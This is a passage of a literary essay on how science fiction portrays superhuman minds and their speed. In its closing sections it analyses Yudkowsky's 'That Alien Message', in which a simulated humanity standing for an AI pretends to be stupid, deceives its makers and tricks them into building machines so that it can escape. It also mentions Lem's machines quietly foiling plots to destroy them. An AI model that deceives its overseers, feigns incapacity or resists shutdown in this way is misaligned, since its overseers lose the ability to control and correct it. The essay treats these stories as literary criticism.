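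Herbert partly explains how the ban could last. Mentats and navigators do some of the forbidden machines' work, so breaking the ban brings less of an advantage. The Guild also has a strong reason to support the ban, because a machine that could navigate would end its monopoly on travel between the stars. These incentives might preserve the ban for centuries, but it is hard to believe that nobody on thousands of planets would secretly build such a machine in ten millennia. In the later novels, engineers on the planet Ix do build one. Characters can break a ban, which gives Herbert a source of plot that the zones can't offer. He also tried a milder restraint in another series, in which an official Bureau of Sabotage has the job of slowing down a computerised government.

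### Did the singularity harm science fiction?

In a 2008 essay for Reactor, Jo Walton called the singularity a terrific idea for a story, maybe for two or three, but too silly for anyone to believe. She complained that it was "inhibiting SF" because most new work had either to call itself post-singularity and describe people beyond our understanding, or to explain why no singularity had happened. She missed aliens, spaceships and technology that was better than ours but still comprehensible.

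Walton compared the singularity to the Gethenians, the people in Ursula Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* who have a gender only once a month. Nobody cites them to tell other writers to stop inventing species with permanent genders. It's a good joke, but Vinge, unlike Le Guin, was making a forecast, so the comparison works only if his forecast is wrong. Walton argued that it was, noting that someone in 1950 who extended the trend in travel speeds would have expected to go faster than light by 1983, yet in 2008 people still flew in jets that were hardly any faster. This is a fair warning about extrapolation, and Vinge had considered that hardware progress might level off. Her remark that computers were only incrementally better than in 1987 has aged badly, now that AI systems help to build their successors.

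Vinge thought the barrier was real and came from a difference in kinds of mind. In the 1997 interview, he said that you could bring Mark Twain to the present and explain everything to him in a day or two, but a goldfish would remain "permanently clueless". At a convention panel that io9 reported in *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?*, Walton objected to a version of this comparison that used Socrates, because he was extraordinary and a random Greek might find our world much harder to understand. She is right about Socrates, but an ordinary Greek could learn in time. Her better argument was that Vinge had written excellent fiction under his constraint, but not all fiction should be written that way, just as nobody would want every poem to be a sonnet.

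In practice, Vinge and Walton disagreed less than it seems. Vinge never told anyone to give up starships, and he won two Hugo Awards for novels that feature them. He thought a modern space opera needed some "almost fantastical assumptions" to be plausible, whereas Walton didn't think an author had to give the reader a justification.

Walton supported her view by quoting Stross, who had called the singularity a turd that Vinge left in the punchbowl of science fiction. *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl*, a chapter of Raulerson's book *Singularities*, also reports the rest of his opinion, that a writer can either ignore something that size or use it as fertiliser. Stross plainly chose to use it, as did Cory Doctorow, Rudy Rucker and others. The chapter concludes that claims that the genre had died were exaggerated, though it may no longer be possible to write straightforward predictions of the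 future in earnest.

At the time, people who followed the genre disagreed about what was wrong with it. Sue Lange, whose *We, Robots* (2007) is another story that stops before takeoff, supported Walton's diagnosis in The Mumpsimus' *The Singularity Trap* (2008). She felt trapped, and found that even a post about a local music festival turned into one about the singularity. But the novelist Paul McAuley, quoted in Farrell's *More on Sociology and Science Fiction* (2010), complained that the genre had too often retreated into daydreams in which starships still crossed the galaxy with ease. Walton couldn't find enough books of that kind, though her evidence was thin, since she had asked for recommendations online and received only one that she wasn't already reading. Worth also cites the anthropologist Judith Berman, who surveyed stories published in 1999 and found many of them nostalgic and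 wary of new technology, so the retreat from the future was under way before most singularity fiction appeared.

Rucker replied in *Fresh SF Futures I* (2008) that any living art form changes. Writers made up the rules of space opera in the 1930s, and writing a fresh novel about spaceships had perhaps become as difficult as writing a fresh doo-wop song. He instead offered a list of neglected subjects, including the afterlife and an infinite flat Earth. Walton was delighted with it.

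The spaceship novel did better than either of them expected. James S. A. Corey's *Leviathan Wakes* (2011) began a long and popular series about people living across the solar system. Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice*, whose narrator used to be the mind of a warship, won the Hugo for best novel in 2014. Arkady Martine won it in 2020 and 2022 for two novels about a galactic empire, and Martha Wells won in 2021 for a novel about a security robot who would rather watch television. Readers seemed to accept Leckie's empire even though she doesn't explain why its capable artificial minds never set off an intelligence explosion.

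If the singularity inhibited writers, it didn't do so for long, and Walton had allowed that it might be "just a fashion". It may still have done some temporary harm, since nobody can count the novels that people gave up on around 2005. These books suggest that Vinge overestimated how many readers a writer would lose by leaving the singularity out, but they don't refute him, since none gives a realistic account of minds far beyond ours.

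Stross is the best example of a writer the genre partly lost. In a blog post quoted by Strange Horizons, he wrote that he was no longer much interested in science fiction and was moving toward urban fantasy. Starships and galactic empires had come to seem as unreal to him as dragons, while the present was full of "magic mirrors with answers to every question", though many of the answers were wrong. He didn't blame Vinge's barrier for his loss of interest.

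## Human witnesses and interpreters of greater minds

When a story includes greater minds and no ban or law of physics restrains them, the writer usually shows them through a human character. In *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, Matthews (2023) finds that most science fiction keeps to a human or detached point of view and leaves the reader to imagine what the alien is thinking. Even writers who want to stress how different a mind is give the reader some familiar point of reference.

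A plot needs a character whose desires and setbacks readers can follow, and a human witness can fill that role when the greater mind's desires are beyond them. The witness also gives readers a way to measure the greater mind. Calling a creature incomprehensible means little until we know who failed to comprehend it and what that person can normally understand. In Jeff VanderMeer's *Annihilation* (2014), a biologist meets a being whose shape she can't settle on. It looks like panes of refracted glass, then a series of layers in an archway, then a huge slug, then a star. Elsewhere she stares at a starfish, a kind of animal she has studied for years, until it makes no sense to her. Readers learn more from her confusion about the starfish than from the monster, because they know that a biologist can normally understand a starfish.

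### The person left behind

Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave*, in which all people and animals become more intelligent, opens with a rabbit slowly working out how to open a trap and escape. Anderson can describe the rabbit's reasoning in full because it is still simpler than ours. He can't do the same for Peter Corinth, a physicist who was already clever and is now far more intelligent than any earlier genius.

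Anderson therefore also follows Archie Brock, a farmhand with an intellectual disability. The change raises everyone's intelligence roughly in proportion, so Brock stays near the bottom of the human scale but reaches about the reader's level. The other workers get bored and leave, and Brock runs the farm with his dog and some circus animals, which are now clever enough to help. Like the reader, he is now intelligent enough to know that he is missing something.

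The geniuses need only a few words, a gesture or a look to talk to each other, since each can guess the rest. Readers couldn't follow these conversations, so Anderson expands the fragments into ordinary English. The expansion reminds us that we are reading a translation, but the translated thoughts are not very strange. Corinth worries about his wife Sheila, who has had a breakdown because of her greater intelligence, and he falls in love with a colleague. Sheila finally uses an electric shock machine on herself to lower her intelligence, a choice that any reader can understand.

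By the end of Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave*, the geniuses have starships and plan to leave Earth to people like Brock, who can inherit it without understanding their plans. Such a witness is safe only while the greater minds leave him alone. Edward, the doctor who narrates the short version of "Blood Music", loses that safety when the intelligent cells infect him.

### An interpreter who need not understand

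The witness in *Blindsight* (2006), by the Canadian novelist Peter Watts, is a professional. In the late twenty-first century, the spaceship *Theseus* travels beyond the edge of the solar system to meet something alien. Most of its crew are specialists whom surgeons and engineers have altered so heavily that people at home couldn't follow their reports. Siri Keeton's job is to turn those reports into something mission control can use. His title is Synthesist, but people also call him a "jargonaut".

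When Siri was eight, surgeons removed half his brain to cure his epilepsy, and he lost most of his empathy. He deals with people by watching them and working out rules for what they do. In an early scene he finds a group of boys beating his friend Pag, who has raised his arms to protect his head. Siri can tell that Pag is afraid the boys will take this as an attack, but he has no particular wish to help. He steps in only because he remembers stories that praise people who do. *Network Ecologies* compares him to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language.

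Siri treats the specialists' work in the same way. If he could understand it, it would hardly be the leading edge of knowledge, so he studies the patterns in what they say and passes on the conclusions. It is hard to see how this would work, because although a messenger can repeat a report without understanding it, shortening one requires deciding what to leave out. A rule book for doing that well would have to contain much of what the specialists know.

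Siri himself fails to understand two minds greater than his own. The commander, Jukka Sarasti, is a vampire, one of an extinct line of human-like predators that geneticists have revived. Siri sees signs in him that would mark a man as a murderer without remorse, but in Sarasti they show only that he is a predator. Siri can still apply his rules, but he can no longer trust the result. Sarasti also hides his eyes behind a dark visor. The ship's AI, which the crew call the Captain, is even more remote. It speaks only to Sarasti, and Siri compares it to a God who "never took your calls".

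Late in the book, the Captain uses Sarasti's dead body to communicate. Siri realises that the Captain may have been giving the orders all along, through a commander whom people found easier to obey than a machine. If so, Siri had been interpreting the wrong mind, and the reader had been misled too by relying on Siri's interpretations, much as readers of *Accelerando* rely on Aineko without knowing it.

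An interpreter who does have to understand the greater mind may fare worse. In Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957), which Matthews also discusses, an intelligent interstellar cloud offers to pass on its knowledge through patterns of light. The first volunteer soon dies of an inflamed brain. The second tries to let new ideas replace old ones whenever they conflict. He lasts a little longer, but some combination of thoughts overwhelms him and he dies too. The deaths make the limit on human understanding a physical one, and they mean Hoyle doesn't have to describe what the cloud knows.

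### Journals and lectures

*Catching crumbs from the table* (Chiang, 2000) has no characters. It takes the form of an editorial in a journal of the future, and according to SuperSummary, Chiang wrote it specifically for the science journal *Nature*. When the story opens, 25 years have passed since anyone submitted original research. The leading scientists are now metahumans, people whom gene therapy altered before birth. They share their findings directly between brains by digital neural transfer, and journals are left to print second-hand accounts in human language.

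Human scientists have therefore become interpreters. Some study the translated papers as scholars study old texts. Others take metahuman devices apart to find the principles behind them, or observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. The editor defends this work as legitimate science. Chiang never explains a metahuman discovery. He marks the limit of human understanding by writing the story as an editorial, which can discuss a journal's policy on such work without describing the results.

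The editor sounds a little less calm when discussing the parents of metahuman children. They can let a child use neural transfer and watch the child become incomprehensible to them, or forbid it and subject the child to a deprivation that Chiang compares to that of Kaspar Hauser, a German youth of the 1820s who claimed to have grown up alone in a dark cell. Almost no parents now choose the therapy.

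The editor ends by reminding readers, as a consolation, that humans invented the technologies that made metahumans possible, and that those humans "were no smarter than we". This doesn't help anyone read the new papers, but it does support the editor's hope that human researchers might find a way to enhance adults until they can follow metahuman work. The metahumans themselves have shown no interest in that project, which suggests that the papers may be obscure because no metahuman cares enough to explain them properly, rather than because no human could follow them. The editor has no way of telling which explanation is right.

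Stanislaw Lem's *Golem XIV* (1973) also consists of documents, but here the greater mind speaks for itself. The American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to plan its strategy. The fourteenth loses interest in strategy and ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to invited guests. Lem surrounds the lectures with a foreword, instructions for visitors and an afterword, all supposedly by human authors.

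Because Golem is giving lectures, Lem doesn't have to show how it thinks when it is alone. Golem simplifies for its audience, so Lem can write at the level of a very clever essayist and let readers imagine the rest. Golem argues, for instance, that living bodies are only the means by which the genetic code is passed on, and that algae, which live on sunlight, are better engineered than mammals. These arguments are at Lem's own level, since he had made similar ones in his nonfiction.

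In a later lecture, Golem explains that intelligence grows in steps, with zones of silence between them. A mind that crosses such a zone can no longer talk to those behind it, and it can't be sure beforehand that it will survive. Another machine, Honest Annie, already refuses to talk to people. Golem eventually stops speaking too, and the afterword can only report people's guesses about why. Golem had told its audience in advance why conversation might end, but none of them could check the explanation.

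### Inside the greater mind

Chiang's "Understand" (1991) comes close to the story that Campbell said nobody could write. After an accident damages his brain, the narrator, Leon Greco, receives an experimental hormone to regrow the lost cells, and he soon becomes too intelligent for any test to measure. He runs away from his doctors, steals more of the hormone and keeps improving.

Early on, Chiang can show Leon's intelligence at work. Leon evades the people who want to study him, and each trick makes sense once he has explained it. Later, Chiang describes Leon's intelligence instead of showing it through tricks. In a passage that Matthews quotes, Leon says he knows his mind in terms of "a language more expressive than any I'd previously imagined", but Chiang doesn't give us a sentence of it. Leon goes on telling his story in English, which he has supposedly outgrown, to readers who could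 hardly interest him. From here on, we know that Leon has had a thought and how much it pleased him, but usually not what it was.

Chiang keeps the story going by adding a second superhuman, Reynolds, who has had the same treatment. Reynolds wants to save humanity, while Leon cares about beauty and the unity of knowledge. Readers can take sides without following either man's reasoning. Reynolds can also outwit Leon, who narrates the story and has been ahead of the reader for most of it. He has planted memories in Leon's mind that seem harmless separately. When Reynolds says the word "Understand", Leon can't stop himself from connecting them, and the connection kills him.

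In *Flowers for Algernon* (1966), Daniel Keyes shows changes in intelligence through the narrator's writing. The novel consists of progress reports by Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability whom surgeons make brilliant for a few months. His spelling and vocabulary improve and then decline with his mind. Near the end, he picks up a book he enjoyed months earlier and finds that he doesn't remember it. Good spelling can only make Charlie seem like an educated writer, so to show greater intelligence, Keyes has him correctly predict that the effects of the operation will wear off.

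Matthews complains that characters usually gain their enhancements without effort or loss. Research suggests that new mental abilities take practice, and that a gain in one often means a loss in another. Leon worries that his mind could become unstable, but he gives up very little that he misses. More realistic trade-offs would also help the writer, since readers can more easily understand a mind that is superhuman at some things and clumsy at others.

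### Predicting the result without the moves

Charlie's forecast suggests that writers who can't reproduce a superior mind's reasoning can still show that it reached the right result. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI, sets out the theory behind this. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, and the entry's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

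Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as it does by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict its moves reliably, but she can be nearly certain that it will beat her. Suppose she guesses each move correctly half the time. Her chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, yet she may be more than 99% sure of losing. As she learns how strong Deep Blue is, she becomes less confident about its next move but more confident that she will lose.

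Arbital describes an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to separate skill from unpredictability. At each turn, the player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Her expectations about the next move are then the same for both opponents, but she expects to beat RandomBlue. Even if she gives sound moves a total probability of 90% at every turn, RandomBlue has only about a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of making 40 moves without a blunder.

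She should also react differently to surprising moves from the two players. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, the move probably has a strength she missed and she should expect to lose sooner, but if RandomBlue makes one, it probably is bad.

Many fictional superintelligences resemble RandomBlue, the chess player that moves at random. They do something baffling that impresses the other characters, but nothing that happens later makes the act look clever. One baffling act doesn't show intelligence, because a random player and a brilliant one look alike on any single move. The writer has to continue the story until the results appear. Lem does this in the afterword to *Golem XIV*, where people plot to destroy the machines and a series of accidents foils their plans. Each accident could be chance, but together they suggest that one of the machines is protecting itself by means nobody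 can trace.

A writer also has advantages that a chess player lacks. She can choose the result first and work backwards to the steps that lead to it. She can spend a month on a decision that her character makes in a second, ask experts, and revise earlier chapters so that the character's plan always allowed for what happened. With these methods she can portray what Vinge called a weakly superhuman mind, one like ours that runs faster. She still can't write a thought that no human could have, so she has to leave a strongly superhuman character's best thinking off the page.

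The forecast also depends on knowing what the other mind wants. Golem's builders could reasonably have expected it to win any war game, but it declined to play. Arbital points out that we can sometimes recognise good methods without knowing the goal. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could infer that the cables carried power efficiently, whatever the power was for. The human scientists in Chiang's editorial rely on such inferences when they take metahuman devices apart. The theory has little to offer for games so simple that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, because superhuman play is impossible in them.

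People who build greater minds, like those who write about them, can't fully predict what those minds will do. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help. The same reasoning applies to agents that build their own successors, so in Good's intelligence explosion, every machine would have to judge a successor whose actions it couldn't fully predict, and humans would only be the first to face this problem.

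### A mind that doesn't say "I"

In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) starts from Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand him. On this view, understanding depends on a shared form of life, including biology, values and culture. An AI designed by another AI might share even less with us than a lion does. Shanahan also considers a mind that is better in kind, which nobody could create by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. He distrusts the benevolent and psychopathic stereotypes of AI in popular fiction because both draw heavily on the values of modern Western society.

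Shanahan then looks for a specific limit of human thought and asks what a mind without it would be like. Anyone who can tell appearance from reality can also wonder whether everything is an illusion. Descartes concluded that he existed because he could not doubt his own thinking. Shanahan argues that this line of thought leaves us with a self cut off from the world and questions about consciousness and survival that no evidence can settle. He thinks evolution built the idea of a lasting self into us because having that idea helps an organism stay alive.

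A machine need not inherit the human idea of a lasting self. Shanahan imagines a society of artificial minds that regularly split and merge, with enough time in between to finish a train of thought. They could investigate the world as well as we do, but they would have little use for that idea. When they reached Descartes's doubt, they would be more likely to conclude "there is thought" than "I think". Shanahan calls a mind that has left such questions behind "post-reflective". He says this is perhaps the only meaningful idea we can form of a mind that transcends the limits of our own.

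By this standard, Leon hasn't gone very far. He says "I" constantly, and Reynolds uses Leon's self-awareness to kill him. Golem comes closer, since according to the instructions for visitors it has no personality in any sense they would recognise.

Shanahan also argues that any mind superior to ours might have to be post-reflective. Advanced thought may require many parallel processes working as an integrated whole, and such a whole could suffer. Once it understood how to escape its suffering, it would want to. It might then have no wish to improve itself or build a successor, and the intelligence explosion would stop after a single step. This argument infers a lot from a guess about parallel processing, and it isn't clear why a machine without our evolved fears would need to be freed from them. Shanahan himself doubts whether we have the concepts to understand all the alternatives. But a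 novelist could use the idea even if it is wrong, because it describes a specific difference from human thought that would affect how a character spoke, made promises or faced death.

### When "incomprehensible" is an excuse

Writers sometimes call a mind incomprehensible because they haven't decided anything about it. In an interview that Matthews quotes, Watts says he was tired of aliens who are basically humans in rubber suits. He also thought it "a bit too easy to throw a big black slab at the audience" and announce that there was no point in trying to understand. (The slab is presumably the monolith from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.) He argued that anything that evolved has to obey natural laws, so we can reason about it. His own aliens have no genes, but he tried to make sure he could justify everything about them.

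Watts's argument applies better to the bodies of greater minds than to their purposes. Natural laws restrict what a mind can do and how much energy it needs, but two minds under the same laws can want completely different things. An artificial mind also needn't have evolved.

In *Solaris* (1961), Lem never explains the purposes of the ocean that covers the planet, but he is exact about the evidence and about how each explanation fails. Scientists have studied the ocean for generations, and Lem describes their theories, quarrels and discredited books at length. The ocean also sends the researchers close copies of people they remember, so it is clearly responding to them in some way. By the end, the reader has learned a great deal about the ocean but still doesn't know what it wants, or whether "want" is the right word.

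A writer can also make an alien mind too familiar. Adrian Tchaikovsky, whose novels include intelligent spiders and octopuses, is constantly tempted to make them more human. He tries to stay comprehensible without "slapping a mask on a human viewpoint". Vinge relied on what readers already know about dogs and packs when he invented the Tines. Matthews thinks such comparisons help readers but can limit how strange the mind seems, and he finds *Blindsight* and *Solaris* stranger than books that draw more on humans and animals.

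Greg Egan sees much less difficulty. In an interview that Matthews cites, he says he asks what his posthuman characters would worry about. In *Permutation City* (1994), people have a crisis when they wake up as software, because the process is new. In *Diaspora* (1997), copying yourself is routine, and the characters worry instead about physics that might help them escape a cosmic disaster. Egan thinks any reasonably empathetic reader can relate to these worries. His approach fits his view that no mind differs from ours in kind. If he is wrong, his characters are only very capable people in unusual circumstances, but readers can still care what happens to them.

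## How fiction represents speed

A mind that differs from ours only in speed is still hard to portray in prose, because two hundred words take about as long to read whether they describe a picnic or the dismantling of Mercury. An author therefore has to convey speed largely through how much text she gives to each stretch of story time.

The French literary theorist Gérard Genette gave critics a vocabulary for narrative speed in *Narrative Discourse* (1972). According to the Living Handbook of Narratology, critics have to distinguish between the time of the story, the time of the text and the time of narrating. Narrative duration is the relation between the first two. Because reading speeds vary, Genette measured the text by its length, so a narrative's speed is the number of years, hours or minutes of story time per page.

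Genette named four basic movements. The table uses the notation of *Narrative Time*, in which ST is the time that passes in the story and NT is the conventional time the text takes up.

| Movement | Relation | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | NT = 0, ST > 0 | Time passes and the text skips it |
| Summary | NT < ST | A few lines cover months or years |
| Scene | NT = ST | Usually dialogue, at about the pace of speech |
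| Pause | NT > 0, ST = 0 | Description, while nothing happens |

*La vitesse de la narration*, a French teaching text, describes narrative speed as ranging from absolute slowness to infinite speed. Live sports commentary keeps a nearly constant speed, but novels change speed all the time.

### Why fast events don't read fast

The speed of a narrative and the speed of the events in it are separate quantities, and what the reader notices depends on both:

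change per page = change per day × days per page.

Suppose computing power doubles every two years, and an author summarises a year in a page. That page covers half a doubling. Later in the book, computing power doubles every day, but the author is writing a scene in which a page of dialogue covers about two minutes. A day would fill 720 such pages, so each covers 1/720 of a doubling. Computing power is doubling 730 times as often as before, but each page covers 1/360 as much of a doubling.

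If the author kept summarising a year per page, each page would contain 365 doublings, and the world would change completely before a character could finish a sentence. Readers get to know characters mostly through scenes, which move at the speed of speech, so a scene can show less of the change as it gets faster.

Stross faced this problem in *Accelerando*. Chapter 1 covers a visit to Amsterdam in a world close to ours and takes up 22 pages in the free PDF edition. The solar system changes beyond recognition during chapter 5, which takes up 41. The first four chapters total 101 pages, and the next four, which cover the period of fastest change, total 147. Stross wrote the chapters as magazine stories, and the space in a magazine doesn't depend on how much changes in the story.

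### The bulletins in *Accelerando*

In chapter 5, Stross interrupts the voyage of the *Field Circus* four times with news from home. He dates the first bulletin to "the fifth decade of the century of wonders", the second to the last million seconds before the discontinuity, and the third to a single moment. These periods shrink from ten years to about twelve days to an instant, so the dates alone suggest acceleration.

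Each bulletin is close to what Genette calls a pause, because Stross describes the state of the solar system and little happens during the description. Most of the change happens between bulletins, while the reader watches the passengers drink, prepare for a lawsuit and fight aliens who have taken the form of lobsters. The reader learns how fast the solar system is changing by comparing one bulletin with another.

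The solar system computes at 10³³ million instructions a second in the second bulletin and 10⁴² million in the fourth, a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. The two bulletins are 25 pages apart, so computing power doubles a little more than once a page, though the scenes between them don't show this growth. Stross doesn't give the fourth bulletin a date, so the reader can't work out how long a doubling takes.

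Few readers can picture either number, and the exponent 42 looks only about a quarter larger than 33. The ratio is easier to grasp as time. In one second, the later solar system does as much computing as the earlier one did in 32 years. Stross makes his own conversions, equating 10³³ with a million billion ordinary human minds. He also writes that the shells around the sun could support a billion civilisations like the earlier one, which is the ratio of the two figures.

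A curious reader can use the figures to check the story. In the first bulletin, Stross gives the solar system about a thousand million instructions a second per gram. The planets weigh roughly 2.7 × 10³⁰ grams, so the total is about 3 × 10³³ million instructions a second, close to the figure in the second bulletin. Computing power has therefore hardly grown between the two bulletins, and Stross warns in the first that it is unlikely to grow soon. The later figure of 10⁴² million instructions a second is harder to believe. If all the sun's light powered that many, each instruction would get about an eighth of the energy needed to erase a single bit at room temperature. The processors would have to run very cold or hardly ever erase anything. I doubt many readers would have noticed if Stross had written 10⁴⁵ instead.

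Stross conveys speed better when he gives a familiar process an unfamiliar length. In the first bulletin, new medicine makes illness, ageing and death a bad bet for insurers, and the deflationary spiral that follows ruins much of the world's stock market in almost fifty hours. The American slump that began in 1929 took about three and a half years to reach the bottom, more than 600 times as long. Readers who know roughly how long a slump lasts can grasp the difference without exponents. The raccoons that people catch programming microwave ovens are funnier, but they show that the world has become strange without showing how quickly.

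He also claims that the previous ten years brought more technological advances than all earlier human history, but nobody knows how to count advances. A more useful comparison uses "a linear extrapolation" to predict as much change by the time the passengers get home as in the preceding fifty thousand years. A straight line underestimates accelerating change, so the reader should expect even more.

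### Two clocks in *Dragon's Egg*

The passengers on the *Field Circus* think at ordinary human speed, so the reader can compare their slow voyage with the faster change at home. Robert L. Forward's *Dragon's Egg* (1980) is built around the same contrast. Forward was a physicist, and his aliens, the cheela, live on a neutron star about twenty kilometres across, where gravity is 67 billion times as strong as on Earth. A cheela is about the size of a sesame seed and weighs as much as a person.

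The cheela's bodies run on nuclear reactions instead of chemistry, and Forward estimates that this makes them live about a million times as fast as humans. At that ratio, one human day is equivalent to a million days for the cheela, or about 2,740 years.

| Human time | Cheela time at a million to one |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 12 hours | 1,370 years |
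| 1 day | 2,740 years |

The ratio depends on what one compares, and experts still disagree about it in the novel's *Technical Appendix*, which is written as extracts from an encyclopedia of 2064. The star turns about five times a second. If one turn counts as a day, the ratio is only 430,000 to one, and a human day lasts about 1,190 cheela years. But the star has no day or night and the cheela never sleep, so other experts prefer to compare lifetimes. A cheela spends about six minutes as a hatchling, six as an apprentice and fifteen as a worker, and none lives longer than about 43 minutes. On this basis the experts settle on roughly a million to one.

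The astronauts in orbit are at first far ahead of the cheela. The appendix's timetable puts the cheela's equivalent of ancient Rome one human day in the past and their Middle Ages twelve hours in the past. The humans then send down their ship's library, which holds about two million books. Their laser transmits 200 million bits a second, but the cheela experience this as 200 bits, or about five words, a second, which is a little slower than most people read.

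Sending the library takes half a human day, which is nearly 1,400 years for the cheela. Even the longest-lived cheela would hear only about a seventeenth of it. By the time the last books arrive, the cheela have had over a thousand years to correct and extend the first ones. Humans are the teachers only "for a brief time", according to Random House's *Dragon's Egg* page. Soon the cheela know so much more than the humans that they encrypt their discoveries before handing them over, and the humans will have to work out much of the science themselves before they can read the rest. In the sequel, *Starquake* (1985), the cheela send scouts to nearby galaxies within a few human hours, according to Kirkus Reviews.

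A thousand years doesn't guarantee progress. Pharaonic Egypt lasted about as long as the cheela experience in one human day, and its technology changed slowly for most of that time. Forward's reversal is believable because the cheela start with a complete modern library and keep wanting to learn. Their speed explains only why the astronauts are still there to see the result.

The difference in speed also makes conversation difficult. If an astronaut takes ten seconds to answer a question, the cheela who asked it waits almost four months. No cheela can be the hero for more than a fraction of a human hour, so Forward keeps introducing new ones and uses the astronauts for continuity. He heads his sections with human dates and times. After several pages with a cheela, the reader can see from the next heading that little human time has passed, which conveys the speed more clearly than the figures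 in the appendix.

Theodore Sturgeon had used the device much earlier in "Microcosmic God", which the SF Encyclopedia's *Sturgeon, Theodore* entry lists as appearing in the April 1941 issue of *Astounding*. Its hero, Kidder, a biochemist living alone on an island, is impatient with the pace of human discovery. He can't make himself think faster, so he creates the Neoterics, tiny intelligent beings who live and breed so quickly that he can watch a civilisation develop. He sets them problems by making their surroundings more dangerous and takes their solutions as his own inventions.

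Kidder soon has inventions he could never have made himself, but he stays in charge because he controls the Neoterics' environment and can kill them if they disobey. The astronauts have no such hold over the cheela. At the end of Sturgeon's story, outsiders threaten the island and the Neoterics put an impenetrable shield over it, so nobody outside can tell how far they have advanced since. Sturgeon tells the story almost entirely from the human side, so he also avoids the difficulty that Campbell, who edited *Astounding*, later raised with Vinge.

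### The prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep*

Vinge opens *A Fire Upon the Deep* by admitting the problem: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." He then shows the Blight waking up as human researchers explore its archive in the Transcend.

Vinge first summarises long stretches of time. The researchers settle in and follow the archive's instructions for building a faster network, and then "Six months passed. A year." By the next scene, the new mind is barely three days old, and Vinge starts counting in days, then hours, then minutes and seconds. Near the end, each second is "as long as all the time before". Taken literally, this phrase describes exponential growth without using numbers, since the Blight's total experience would double every second, growing about a thousandfold in ten seconds and a millionfold in twenty.

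When the Blight discovers that a frigate is escaping with something dangerous on board, it has only seconds left. In ten seconds, its surroundings change more than a human civilisation would in ten thousand years. A thousand years of change a second is about thirty billion times the human rate, and much faster than the rate at which the cheela change.

Vinge gives the researchers' first year about 360 words and the last three seconds before the frigate's jump about 330. Each passage takes a little over a minute to read, so the narrative slows roughly ten-million-fold from the first to the second. The second passage takes longer to read than its events take to happen, a case that Genette's four movements don't include. The American critic Seymour Chatman called it "stretch", and film audiences know it as slow motion.

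So Vinge represents faster thought by slowing the narration. In those three seconds, the Blight searches the hull with a laser, finds a sensor that the ship can't ignore, and gets its own programs aboard through a back door in the ship's code. The reader can follow each step because the narration moves at the Blight's speed. The humans' reactions show how little time has passed. Cameras on the bridge show their eyes widening and "the beginning of a scream", which they have no time to finish.

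Even the Blight can't do everything at the speed of thought. Its programs reach the ship's computers with less than five milliseconds to spare, but the jump has become a mechanical process that no software can stop, and the frigate explodes. Afterwards the Blight has to build transport and communications, and "minutes and hours" pass, which Vinge calls an enormous stretch of time. It may seem long to the reader too, after a page that covers only three seconds.

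### Humanity as the fast mind

In all these stories, the reader experiences time at the same slow pace as the human characters. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story "That Alien Message" makes humans the fast ones instead. Rational Animations adapted it into an animated film of the same name in 2024. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars begin to become either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, one star every second. People record the changes as a string of ones and zeros. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when the string is 4,194,304 bits long.

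The bits form a picture. Ten years later another arrives, and the scientists learn that the pictures show objects moving in five-dimensional space. The third picture shows them how the motion changes, and by the fifth they can predict what they will see. Millennia later, they realise that the creatures in the pictures are trying to teach them the word for "rock". The creatures are not very bright, and they are running our universe as a computer simulation.

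Humanity decides to look stupid while it plans its escape. Most people go into frozen storage, leaving nine geniuses at a time to run the Earth. Eventually the humans persuade the aliens to give them an internet connection, then build tiny machines in the aliens' world by tricking someone into mixing chemicals that arrive by mail. The aliens never suspect anything. Half a billion years pass for humanity in the three days between the aliens' first attempt to talk and the end.

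At that ratio, one alien second is about 1,900 human years, and humanity thinks about sixty billion times as fast as its makers. Yudkowsky's humans stand for an AI, and the aliens for programmers who think they can study it at leisure. The change of viewpoint works well because no character has to be incomprehensible. The nine geniuses are just clever people with plenty of time, and readers can imagine being one of them.

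Yudkowsky also argued that each bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits could in principle single out one possibility in a million. In the story, humanity receives over four million bits in the first picture alone. He thought a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam might be considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame.

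Readers at Overcoming Bias, the blog where the story first appeared, raised two good objections. One pointed out that the humans could decode the pictures only because they had grown up in a world with many other things to see. A mind that had received nothing but the flickering would have had much less knowledge to draw on. Another doubted that an AI could learn human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because any number of alien species might have filmed the same thing, and more thinking would not reveal which one had.

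Fast thinkers also have to wait for their experiments. If waiting takes up a fifth of a research project, even infinitely fast thought makes the project only five times as fast. How much this matters depends on what the fast minds are made of. Waiting hardly slows the cheela because their laboratories run on the same nuclear reactions as their bodies. It should slow the Neoterics more, since ordinary chemicals wouldn't react any faster for them.

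Yudkowsky's humans reduce the wait in several ways. They extract more information from each picture than the aliens would, and they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens who ran them. They simulate chemistry instead of testing it, and spend a century working out how the aliens' equivalent of proteins folds, while only a twentieth of a second passes for the aliens. They also use each generation of machines to build a faster one.

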